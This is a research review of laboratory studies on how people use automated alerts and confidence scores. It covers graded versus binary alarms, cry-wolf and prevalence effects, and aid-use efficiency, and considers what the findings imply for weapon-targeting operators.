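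Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so a student whose detector is right in 92% of its silences should leave 92% of them unchecked. This can't be quite right, because the student can't tell which 8% to check, so if one silence is worth checking, they all are. In later experiments with the same simulator, Schuler found that students scored about four steering points less on trials with a check. Checking a silence from the weak detector could save at most five points, and only in the 8% of cases where there was a threat. Students would therefore have scored best by never checking a silence, and those given predictive values still came closest to doing that.

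Schuler also found in the original data that students with hit and correct rejection rates moved further from that policy as the trials went on. With the weak detector, 6 of the 20 checked nearly every silence in the first half of the trials, and 11 did in the second.

The good result for the overall success rate probably depends on how common threats were. In the launcher case the overall success rate is 95%, a high figure that doesn't reveal the 499 false alerts. A detector that never gave an alert would score higher, at 99.8%.

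Du and colleagues had no group that worked without any figures, so their result might mean that predictive values help people or that hit rates confuse them. Schuler included one in an experiment with 78 students. One group got no figures, another got predictive values, and a third got the same values expressed as frequencies. The detector was right 67% of the time when it gave an alert and 75% of the time when it stayed silent. By the last 25 trials, the groups' average total scores were 276, 280 and 284, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

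Schuler's students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so those without figures could work out how reliable the detector was. Its alerts and silences were also about equally reliable, so the predictive values were less informative than in the earlier experiment. Operators in combat get much less feedback, so the figures might help them more, but neither experiment tested that.

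### Missing what is rarely there

A person who checks an alert can also make mistakes, and people are especially likely to miss rare targets, a tendency psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained a target, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

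Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before answering "target". This shift in response bias averaged 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. According to the leading theory, people also give up the search sooner when targets are rare.

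Answering "no" more readily when targets are rare is to some extent correct under Bayes's rule. If launchers are rare, a shape that looks vaguely like a launcher probably isn't one, and a person who answers "no" will usually be right. But the few errors this produces are all misses, which may be the errors that matter most.

The average of 1.8 may be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The shift was also larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. People who are told after nearly every search that there was no target learn to expect none, so operators who seldom find out whether they were right may show a smaller shift. Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference in the size of the shift between novices and professional searchers such as radiologists.

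Inattention may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for common or rare targets and attributed most misses to mind wandering. One remedy is to insert known targets into the search and give feedback on them afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that this reduced misses, but mostly for the kind of target they had inserted. Practice targets that look like one type of launcher may therefore do little to help operators find another.

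The base rate is higher among the alerts a person checks than among everything the software scans. In the launcher case, 0.2% of all vehicles are launchers, compared with about 4% of flagged vehicles, or 28% with the better detector. Fewer false alarms would save the person work and probably also make them less likely to dismiss a real launcher.

### Ceasing to answer

After many false alerts, people may respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. The alarm had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Only the base rate of faults differed between groups, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. The students knew the alarm's record but could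 not check individual alarms.

When 10% of alarms were true, the students ended up answering about 16% of them. When 70% or 90% were true, they answered almost all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

A right answer earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so a student whose alarms were 90% false did best by ignoring them all. Ignoring them also left more time for the other task, a series of sums. The cry-wolf effect can therefore look like carelessness or distrust when the operator is responding correctly to a low predictive value. Ignoring alarms becomes dangerous when a miss does more harm than the operator's incentives reflect.

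In further experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students who could check alarms against other data ignored far fewer of them, even when checking took more effort. A heavier workload led them to ignore alarms again. Schuler's drone experiments suggest that people may still ignore alerts they can check. When 18% of alerts were true, the share that students dismissed without looking rose from 8% in the first quarter of the session to 36% in the last. When 67% were true, it stayed at about 2%.

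### When a low predictive value is good enough

An alert that is real only 4% of the time may still be worth having if a miss is very costly. Call the positive predictive value p, the cost of ignoring a real target M, and the cost of acting on a false alert F. Ignoring an alert costs p × M on average, and acting on it costs (1 − p) × F. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting on an alert is a 1% chance that it is real. A miss could easily be that much worse when the alert warns of incoming rockets and a false alarm only sends soldiers into a shelter for five minutes, so alerts that are right 4% of the time would be more than enough to act on. If the action is a missile strike and the other 96% of alerts are mostly civilian trucks, the harm from a false alarm (F) is enormous and the threshold may be close to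 100%.

Usually the operator can also check before acting, at some loss K. If the check reliably shows whether the target is real, it is better than ignoring the alert when p is above K ÷ M, where M is the loss from missing a real target. It is better than acting at once when p is below 1 − K ÷ F, where F is the loss from a mistaken strike. Schuler sets out a similar calculation. With invented losses of 1 for a check, 100 for a missed launcher and 1,000 for a mistaken strike, checking is the best choice for any predictive value between 1% and 99.9%. An alert that is only 4% likely to be real is worth checking, and one that is 99% likely still doesn't justify firing without a check. The hard part is setting the loss for a mistaken strike, which is a moral and legal judgment that has to be made before the formula can be used.

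The formula also assumes that operators keep responding to alerts. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that designers typically set thresholds low because they expect misses to do more harm than false alarms, and that operators may then ignore the alerts. If operators answered only 16% of alerts, as in the least reliable plant, they would respond to about 3 of the 19 flagged launchers. A stricter threshold that flagged 15 launchers and kept operators responding would do better.

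Low thresholds don't always backfire. Schuler reports that in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, student pilots did better with a system that produced four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers of each.

Operators also have limited time. Finding 19 launchers among 518 alerts takes about 27 checks per launcher, compared with fewer than 4 with the better detector. An operator who has time for only 100 checks must choose which alerts to check, and this is the main reason to grade them by likelihood.

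## Graded and binary alerts in detection experiments

A graded alert gives the operator a reason to check some alerts before others. Suppose that software gives 100 alerts and 40 of them mark real targets. On a binary display all 100 look alike, so an operator with time for 40 checks will find about 16 targets. If the software splits the same alerts into two levels according to their scores, the result might look like this:

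| | Real targets | False alerts | Total | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 32 | 8 | 40 | 80% |
| Caution | 8 | 52 | 60 | 13% |
| All alerts | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |

An operator who checks 40 warnings will find 32 targets. Grading also helps an operator who has no time to check, because acting on the warnings and ignoring the cautions produces 16 mistakes, while treating every alert alike produces at least 40.

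The second threshold does not improve the detector itself, and it separates the alerts only as well as the underlying scores allow. It also gives the operator an excuse to neglect the cautions, eight of which are real.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alerts in 1988 and tested a version with four levels, from no signal to an urgent alarm. Clark and Bustamante (2008) report in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* that people did better at both their primary and secondary tasks with it, without needing to give it more attention. Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey later added an argument about trust. Because a yellow light only means "possibly", a false one isn't plainly an error the way a false red light is, so operators may be less likely to learn to ignore the system.

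### Answering fewer of the wrong alerts

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared three versions of an alert in a simulated chemical plant like the one in Manzey and colleagues' study of ignored alarms. Forty-four students did sums while the system checked about six containers a minute. Thirty percent of the containers were faulty. After each alert, a student had five seconds to press a repair button or let the container go, and could not inspect it.

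All three versions had the same sensitivity (a d′ of 1.7) and flagged the same number of containers, 68 out of 100, of which about 29 were faulty. They differed only in whether they had two, three or four color levels, counting the green light for "ok". The students practiced first and then learned what share of the alerts in each color were real.

| Version | Color | Alerts | Faulty containers | Alerts answered |
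|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 1 |

Students with graded alerts answered 28 or 29 alerts in total, not significantly fewer than the 38 in the binary group, but they chose better which ones to answer. Since nobody could see inside the containers, the number of wrong decisions can be worked out from the counts. Students made about 35 with two alert levels, 22 with three and 18 with four, and all of these differences were statistically significant.

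Nearly all the improvement was a drop in unnecessary repairs, from about 22 to around 10. Misses did not fall significantly. Wiczorek and colleagues call misses the more safety-relevant error, which is surely true in a chemical plant. But an operator with a weapon can do terrible harm with either kind of error, so a display that prevented some unnecessary strikes would be valuable even if it didn't help the operator find more targets.

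Wiczorek and Manzey had run a similar comparison of two and three levels, also published in 2014. In that experiment, students answered about 70% of the binary alerts, of which 43% were real. With graded alerts, they answered 99% of the red ones (88% real) and 31% of the yellow ones (29% real). This was 47% of all graded alerts, so the graded display led students to ignore more alerts than the binary one did. Most of the alerts they ignored were false. They also did better at their other task with the graded display, unlike the students in the later experiment. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest this was because the later binary group answered only about 55% of its alerts, so a graded display could save less time.

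Graded alerts also helped in experiments with simulated flights. Clark and Bustamante had 40 students keep an aircraft level, manage its fuel and respond to engine alerts on two 20-minute flights. Answering an alert opened a display with more information about the engines. Graded alerts made the students' decisions more accurate, especially when only 10% of alerts were real. When 90% were real, students could answer every alert and seldom be wrong, which left little room for graded alerts to improve their decisions. In *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, Bustamante (2005) had earlier given 30 students similar tasks and found that they responded to more true alarms when alerts were graded, whether the workload was low or high.

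The kind of error the software tends to make also seems to matter. Clark, Ingebritsen and Bustamante (2010) tested each type of alert with software prone to false alarms and software prone to misses. Graded alerts improved decisions when the software was prone to false alarms. This makes sense, because grading helps operators sort the alerts they see but can't help with targets that trigger no alert. Clark and colleagues suggest using graded alerts on drone displays and flight decks. Bustamante and collaborators ran all three flight experiments, so the results are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

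### Would a better threshold have done the same?

The binary alert in the chemical plant experiment was a weak comparison for the graded alerts. It used the same threshold as the lowest graded level, which is a fair way to hold the software constant, but that threshold suited the task badly. Students lost two points for either an unnecessary repair or a missed fault. Because only 43% of alerts were real, they would have done best by ignoring every alert and accepting 29 misses. Students in the binary group responded to more than half of the alerts and made about 35 mistakes.

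The students with four levels answered every red alert, two-thirds of the amber ones and almost none of the yellow. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that these students may have reduced four levels to two, treating yellow as green. In that case they were using a binary alert with a stricter threshold. Such an alert would have flagged 34 containers, 23 of them faulty. A student who answered all 34 would have made 11 unnecessary repairs and let 6 faulty containers through. That is 17 mistakes in all, compared with about 18 for the four-level group.

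So the whole advantage of the four-level alert could have come from moving one threshold. Wiczorek had already found, in a 2012 experiment with Merkel, that a stricter binary threshold can make people more willing to respond to alerts without increasing their misses overall. An experiment that only compares a graded alert with a low-threshold binary alert can't show whether the grading or the threshold made the difference. It needs a third group that uses a binary alert with the best threshold for the task.

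Still, the best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and in the plant both stayed fixed for the whole session. In war they change, and a graded alert lets the operator decide each time which levels to act on. None of these experiments changed the stakes partway through, so they could not have detected this advantage.

Thresholds can also leave a middle range where the software gives no answer. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, tested how wide that range should be. In the experiment, 115 students searched for an abnormal cell among five gray polygons shown for two seconds. One group had no help. The other four had software with a d′ of 2 that labeled the picture "abnormal" or "normal", and in three of these groups it gave no label for doubtful pictures.

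| Gap between thresholds (standard deviations) | Pictures judged, of 100 | Share of judgments correct | Wrong judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (binary) | 100 | 84% | 16 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 90% | 8 |
| 1.5 | 64 | 94% | 4 |
| 2.25 | 47 | 96% | 2 |

A wide gap makes the software's verdicts more trustworthy, but the person then has to judge more than half the pictures alone, including those hardest for the software. Students with any of the four aids did better than those without one. Students with one of the three graded aids did slightly better than those with the binary aid, but the difference (a correlation of 0.13) could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The width of the gap made no reliable difference either.

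Swanson reports one earlier result in which width did matter. In a simulated baggage-screening task run by her adviser, Jason McCarley, people were more willing to use a graded aid than a binary one, and they preferred a graded aid that often gave a verdict to an equally sensitive one that rarely did. This suggests that people soon lose interest in a system that seldom gives a verdict, even if its verdicts are nearly always right.

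### How much of the aid's value people waste

Comparing two displays shows which is better, but both could be far below what is possible. Signal detection theory supplies an upper limit. Suppose a person and a machine examine the same picture and make independent errors. The best way to combine them is a weighted average of their evidence, with more weight on whichever is more sensitive. The sensitivity of the pair is then:

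d′ideal = √(d′operator² + d′aid²)

A person and a machine that each have a d′ of 2 could reach 2.83 together, and any shortfall is value that the person has wasted.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the shortfall in three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 participants. Participants had to name the more common color in a square of random blue and orange dots, split 52% to 48%. The cover story was about geologists sorting a mineral. In half of the scored trials, an aid with a d′ of 3 answered first, and participants knew it was right 93% of the time.

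In the first and third experiments, the aid showed a color and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second experiment, it showed only the color. The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 with the numbers and by 0.55 without them, so the numbers made no apparent difference.

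Across all three experiments, participants had a d′ of about 2.2 alone and 2.7 with the aid. The ideal was about 3.7, so they gained roughly a third of what they could have gained. They did worse than the aid would have done by itself. Bartlett and McCarley compared their performance with what various strategies would have produced:

| Strategy | Its d′ compared with the participants' |
|---|---|
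| Weighted average of both sets of evidence (ideal) | 1.00 higher |
| Plain average of both sets of evidence | 0.92 higher |
| Best possible use of the aid's color alone | 0.69 higher |
| Always following whichever is better, person or aid | 0.29 higher |
| Following the aid in 93% of disagreements | 0.11 higher |
| Settling disagreements by coin toss | 0.27 lower |

The table shows that perfect use of the numbers would have added only about 0.31 to perfect use of the color alone, so most of the waste came from how people handled the color, which every participant saw. The plain average comes very close to the ideal, so the difficulty of working out the correct weights does not explain why people fell short.

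Participants seem to have leaned toward the aid's answer, but not far enough. When an aid that is right 93% of the time answers "orange", the odds are 93 to 7 in favor of orange, and a person should need much less evidence than usual to agree. For someone with a d′ of 2.2, the best threshold moves by ln(93 ÷ 7) ÷ 2.2, or about 1.2 standard deviations, but participants moved theirs by about half that. A different model, in which each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, fitted the data about equally well, but only by assuming that this share varies from person to person with no pattern.

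Participants could have gained most of the benefit of the aid's numerical ratings by following a simple rule. The aid's evidence followed known bell curves, so a rating of 2.14 meant odds of roughly 600 to 1 that the aid was right, while a rating of 0.2 meant odds of less than 2 to 1. If participants had followed the aid whenever its rating was above 0.5 and otherwise used their own judgment, they would have been right about 96% of the time. The aid alone was right 93% of the time, and participants using it were right about 90% of the time.

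Participants had not been told what a value such as 2.14 meant, but the obscurity of the number does not seem to explain their poor performance. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) compared five formats on the same task: the raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal expression of confidence, and words combined with a visual scale. Performance was similar with all five and again far below the ideal. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) also found that people did not rely appropriately on an aid that used rings to show likelihood in a sonar task.

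Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people save effort by not reading and remembering the rating on every trial. That would explain why a clearer format doesn't help, since people who have stopped reading the rating won't notice that it is easier to read. It also matters that the advice came from a machine. McCarley reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that pairs of a person and an automated aid used their shared information less efficiently than pairs of people.

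*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicates the colored-dot result, finding the same waste when people search for targets in luggage. The waste depends on how good the aid is. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) compares aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People used the worst aid almost ideally, but the paper describes their use of the best one as highly inefficient. Wasting advice substantially hurts performance only when the advice is good. For a person with a d′ of 2.2, ideal use of an aid that is right 60% of the time gives a d′ of 2.26, so that person could ignore the aid completely and still perform almost as well.

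### Why the results differ

People who could see the evidence for themselves tended to get little from the levels. In the chemical plant task, students had only the color of the light to go on, and they followed it closely. In the dot and cell experiments, participants could look at a picture and seem to have relied on what they saw. The flight simulators fall in between. Students could get more information about the engines, but only after answering the alert, so the level influenced whether they looked.

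This suggests that graded alerts help operators decide where to look, but help much less as extra evidence about something they are already looking at. Search experiments fit this idea. St. John and Manes (2002) used an aid that ranked possible target locations on a five-level scale, and people did better with it than with a binary one. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe had untrained observers search artificial displays with computer marks that either all looked the same or varied with the strength of the computer's evidence. People generally did better with the varying marks. In both cases the grades could guide people's eyes before they had made a decision. For a targeting display, this would favor grading the boxes on a wide-area map over adding a percentage to the gunsight once the gunner has the vehicle in view.

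Competing tasks are another possible explanation, because the plant and the flight simulators had them and the dot and cell experiments didn't. A busy operator has more to gain from knowing which alerts to skip. But *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) found no such gain in four experiments where participants did a tracking or memory task while a cockpit display warned of approaching aircraft. Lower alert thresholds produced more false alarms and hurt performance on the other task, and alerts with three levels instead of two did not reduce that harm.

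Graded alerts may have failed to help because even a mild alert breaks a pilot's concentration before the pilot has heard that it is mild. Colcombe found that audible alerts tended to pull attention quickly to the traffic display at the expense of the other task. Wickens and Colcombe also found no benefit from graded alerts in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), but Colcombe worked on both studies, so the two null results may not be independent. The problem they studied is real, and they note that false alarms may make up well over half the alarms in some air traffic control systems. The null results may not carry over to visual alerts, because a silent yellow box on a map should interrupt less than a sound.

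The number of levels probably matters less than where the thresholds lie. In the chemical plant, the four-level alert beat the three-level one mainly because it split a large group of yellow alerts, 29% of them real, into an amber group worth answering half the time and a yellow group worth ignoring. An extra level gives operators more to learn, so it is useful only if it changes what they should do.

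A recent baggage-screening experiment suggests that extra alert levels can make detection worse, but it was too small to establish this. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave students nine seconds per bag and software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The binary version displayed "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe". With the 90% software, students' detection sensitivity (d′) was about 2.8 with the binary alert and 1.87 with the graded one, compared with 2.56 for the software alone. At the lower reliabilities, the two versions did not differ significantly.

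Zhou argues that when the software is nearly always right, extra messages only confuse people. At 90% reliability, 16 bags in 100 got one of the two intermediate messages, compared with 64 at 70%, so the extra levels had fewer chances to help. But the harm is surprisingly large. Zhou estimates the students' unaided d′ at about 2, which means they would have done better to ignore the graded messages. With only six students in each reliability group, one or two who misunderstood the messages could have produced this result. Zhou recruited 21 students and analyzed 18, but explains the exclusion of only one.

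Rieger, Marx and Manzey (2025) report that graded alerts raised the hit rate for rare targets without increasing false alarms, a contrasting result that may matter more for weapons. In the chemical plant experiment, where 30% of containers were faulty, graded alerts had not significantly reduced misses. People are most inclined to dismiss rare targets, so there may be more misses for a strong alert to prevent when targets are rare.

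### From students to weapon operators

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students, and the targets were dots, polygons and imaginary containers. For some purposes this is an advantage, because the experimenter knows which alerts are real and can give two groups identical software while changing only the display. If students neglect a helpful rating in a quiet room, with feedback after every picture, there is no reason to assume that a soldier under fire will use it. Detection research has also long found that people adjust too little to a change in odds or payoffs, a tendency known as the "sluggish beta", and soldiers probably share it.

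But practice might make a difference, since the dot experiments lasted only 45 minutes. An operator who works with the same display for months could learn that an alert rated 0.2 is worthless and one rated 2 is almost certainly real, if someone tells them which alerts were real. It is still unclear whether operators with that much practice use levels better than students do, but researchers could test this without putting anyone in danger.

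The simulated software was also more consistent than real software. It drew its ratings from fixed bell curves, so a rating meant the same thing from the first trial to the last. A real detector's scores can become far too high in cloud or on new terrain, and many of its "warning" alerts would then be false but look the same as before. An operator who had learned to answer every red alert, as the students in the plant experiment did, would answer the false ones too. None of the experiments tested what happens when the meaning of an alert level changes without notice.

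The ideal-use formula has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the person and the machine make independent errors. That was true in the dot experiments, where the aid's errors were unrelated to what the participant saw. But camouflage, smoke and distance can cause a gunner and a detector to misjudge the same vehicle. Their agreement is then weaker evidence, and the best possible result is lower than the formula gives. The finding that people achieved one-third of the possible gain therefore applies to the laboratory, and operators in the field could be losing less of that gain than it suggests.

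The stakes may change which mistake people make. Participants in the dot task lost at most five points for a wrong answer, and they mostly erred by trusting themselves too much. Soldiers may have fears that losing points can't reproduce. One who thinks a missile is seconds away might follow a red alert without looking, and one who fears killing a civilian might refuse to follow any alert.

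## Confidence shown case by case in decision-aid experiments

An alert draws the operator's attention, while a recommendation offers an answer, such as "hostile" or "send the second drone", that the operator has to accept or override. A confidence score for each recommendation should make that choice easier.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect ice on the aircraft and deal with it. Half the pilots knew only how often the network was right overall, while the other half saw a graph of its confidence that updated from case to case. Pilots with the graph had fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the network's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

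The confidence scores in that experiment were unusually informative. The network was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*). Many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice. If there had been only two possible answers, this would have given them the right answer three times out of four. But they also rejected the quarter of low-confidence advice that was correct, which is disuse.

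The pilots also had to watch a panel for equipment failures, and both groups missed every one. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the graph added no burden. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, objects that neither group could have done worse, so the result can't show whether the graph took up attention.

### A shift in bias without a gain in accuracy

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence scores that revealed less about the correct answer. Each of 131 students ran 200 missions, choosing the better of two uncrewed vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others would discover it. Each mission weighted these factors differently, and conditions such as rain could change the figures. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to accept the advice or pick the other vehicle, and learned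 after each mission whether they had chosen correctly.

For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. The labels were accurate. In every 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

| | Group without labels | Group with labels | "Somewhat confident" missions | "Highly confident" missions |
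|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.3 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 |

The last two columns cover only the group with labels. Both groups chose the right vehicle about 85% of the time, and the labels had no overall effect on trust or workload. But the students clearly used the labels. When the label was "somewhat confident", they took longer and rejected more of both the wrong and the correct advice.

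Signal detection theory explains how people can use a label and gain nothing from it. Here the "signal" is correct advice, so d′ measures how well a student tells correct advice from wrong advice, and c measures how readily the student accepts advice. If a student accepts the advice whenever the recommended vehicle looks good enough, a "highly confident" label lowers that cut-off without making the student's impression of the vehicle more accurate. The student then accepts more correct advice and more wrong advice.

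Such a shift can still help if the advice has become more or less likely to be right, because a lower cut-off for accepting advice makes sense when nearly all of it is right. In this experiment, the shift saved students less than one mission in 50. If they had treated "somewhat confident" advice the way they treated "highly confident" advice, they would have accepted about one more correct recommendation and two more wrong ones in every 50 missions.

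A larger shift would not have helped much. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best cut-off is:

best c = −ln(odds that the advice is right) ÷ d′

For a student with a d′ of 1.85, this gives −0.22 for advice that is right 60% of the time and −1.19 for advice that is right 90% of the time. The students' actual values were −0.23 and −0.53, so they used the doubtful advice almost perfectly but were too wary of the confident advice. Assuming the usual normal distributions, even perfect use of the labels would have added only about two correct missions in 100. The students had already picked the right vehicle 83% of the time in practice missions without any aid.

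The labels could have saved a lot of time. A student who accepted every "highly confident" recommendation without looking would have been right 90% of the time. Students who did look were right about 88% of the time and spent some ten seconds on each decision. They had nothing else to do, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that this may be why the labels failed here when graded alerts had helped students with a second task. (With a weapon, of course, accepting advice unseen would mean acting on one wrong recommendation in ten.)

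Accuracy did improve when the display showed students how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account, as it did in half the missions. With these details, they accepted 91% of correct advice instead of 86%, and their d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15. A person could check the aid's calculation for omissions, such as a missing rain symbol if the aid had overlooked the rain. Even so, students rejected no more of the wrong advice than they did without the details, and a "somewhat confident" label did not help them use the details better.

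### When the score holds most of the information

A confidence score can help more when people can hardly see the target. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. The students then saw a message that an enemy target could be present, with a colored bar and a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%. The figures were accurate, so a quarter of the images marked 25% contained a target. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, repeated the experiment with 115 students and analyzed data from 106 of them.

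Spain found that students with the aid were no more sensitive than a group that never had it (a d′ of 0.29 compared with 0.31). Their response bias changed a lot, from +0.26 when the aid showed 25% to −0.54 when it showed 75%. The sensitivity comparison probably hides a benefit, because the 0.29 seems to be an average of values calculated separately for each confidence level. Within a level, every image has the same score, so the score can't help a student tell one image from another.

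Students' accuracy, however, estimated roughly from the same averages, was about 56% without the aid, 61% when it showed a score of 25%, and 65% when it showed 75%. Letting the score influence their answers improved accuracy because the images alone helped so little.

Students could have gained much more by always answering "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25%, which would have made them right three-quarters of the time. Instead, they answered "target" for 75% of the images marked 75% and for 36% of those marked 25%. A score of 25% is as good a sign that there is no target as 75% is that there is one, but it moved the students' bias only half as far. Perhaps they read "25% confident" as "the aid doesn't know", when it meant "probably no target". Showing the words "probably no target" might help, though neither experiment tried it.

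High scores also produced more false alarms. On the poorer images in Spain and Bliss's experiment, students reported a target in 57% of the empty scenes without an aid, 41% when the aid showed 25%, and 81% when it showed 75%. Reporting more targets at 75% is partly reasonable when most images with that score contain one and a false alarm loses only a point, but not when a false alarm could lead to a mistaken strike.

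The aid's reputation affected students too. Some read that it was highly advanced (the "expert" aid) and others that it was obsolete (the "novice" aid), although its performance was the same. At a score of 50%, which gave no information, students with the "expert" aid reported targets in 68% of the empty scenes, compared with 58% for the "novice" aid. At a score of 75%, the rates were 87% and 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On clearer images, reputation made no difference. A manufacturer's claims may therefore influence operators most when images are hard to make out.

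### People who can check for themselves

Spain compared an aid that displayed confidence scores with no aid at all. Measuring what the scores add requires a group that has the same aid without them. Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment had such a group, and so did the one in Price's dissertation. In Price's experiment, 100 young adults each made 60 choices of a prescription drug plan from tables of 15 plans, with 45 seconds per choice. An aid suggested a plan, and they could agree, disagree, or look at a short list of alternatives first. One group saw no confidence scores. The other four saw them as a number, a pie chart, words or a simple drawing of a face.

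For half the choices, the scores were accurate. Suggestions marked 25%, for example, were right a quarter of the time. People shown the scores chose the best plan in about 71% of these cases, compared with 69% for people without them. Price found that the type of display had no effect on trust, accuracy or speed. People without scores also questioned the aid more when its suggestions were less reliable, because they could check each suggestion against the table. Graded alerts, too, had helped less when people could see the evidence for themselves.

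For the other half, the scores were unrelated to accuracy, and the aid was right 67% of the time whatever score it displayed. Price argues that low scores then led people to distrust good advice. This is doubtful, because the group that saw no scores also followed the aid less on the questions with a hidden score of 25%. Those questions may have been harder.

### Learning what a score means

The scores in most of these experiments were accurate, whereas real detectors are often overconfident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. They showed 200 online participants moving colored dots for one second, then an AI's judgment of which color had more dots and its confidence in that judgment. Participants decided whether the AI was right. Each color actually had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information.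 The AI was right half the time, and participants got feedback after each of the 50 trials.

Each person saw one of four kinds of score:

| Kind of score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
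| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the trials, people shown overconfident or underconfident scores did as well as those shown standard ones. The group shown overconfident scores accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% in the last ten trials.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a model that has two adjustable numbers:

log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log odds of the displayed score

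In the model, b is how much a person trusts the AI regardless of its score, and w is how strongly a higher score raises the person's belief that the AI is right. After each trial, the model adjusts both in proportion to how surprising the result was. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and w rose from about 0.5 to 2.8. The AI's perceived accuracy at a displayed score of 60% therefore fell from about 70% to about 32%.

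Reversed scores were much harder to use. In that group, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. These people hadn't learned to read the scores backwards and mostly ended up ignoring them. Scores could be reversed in war if decoys look more like the tanks in the training pictures than real, camouflaged tanks do, because the decoys would then get the highest scores.

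Learning was easier in the experiment than it would be in war. Participants learned the correct answer within seconds, and the scores separated right from wrong answers so well that someone who used them perfectly would have been correct 97% of the time. The error in the scores also stayed the same throughout, whereas a real detector can become overconfident under cloud. An operator who had learned to discount its scores under cloud might keep discounting them after the sky cleared.

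People may not notice small errors in confidence scores. In two experiments, Nizri and colleagues showed people either a model's raw probabilities or calibrated ones. In one, 150 people decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and in the other, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Calibration hardly changed how closely their decisions followed the probabilities, and it had no significant effect on trust. The raw rain forecasts were off by about nine percentage points on average, which is hard to detect in 20 cases. Developers therefore can't count on users to complain when the scores are somewhat wrong.

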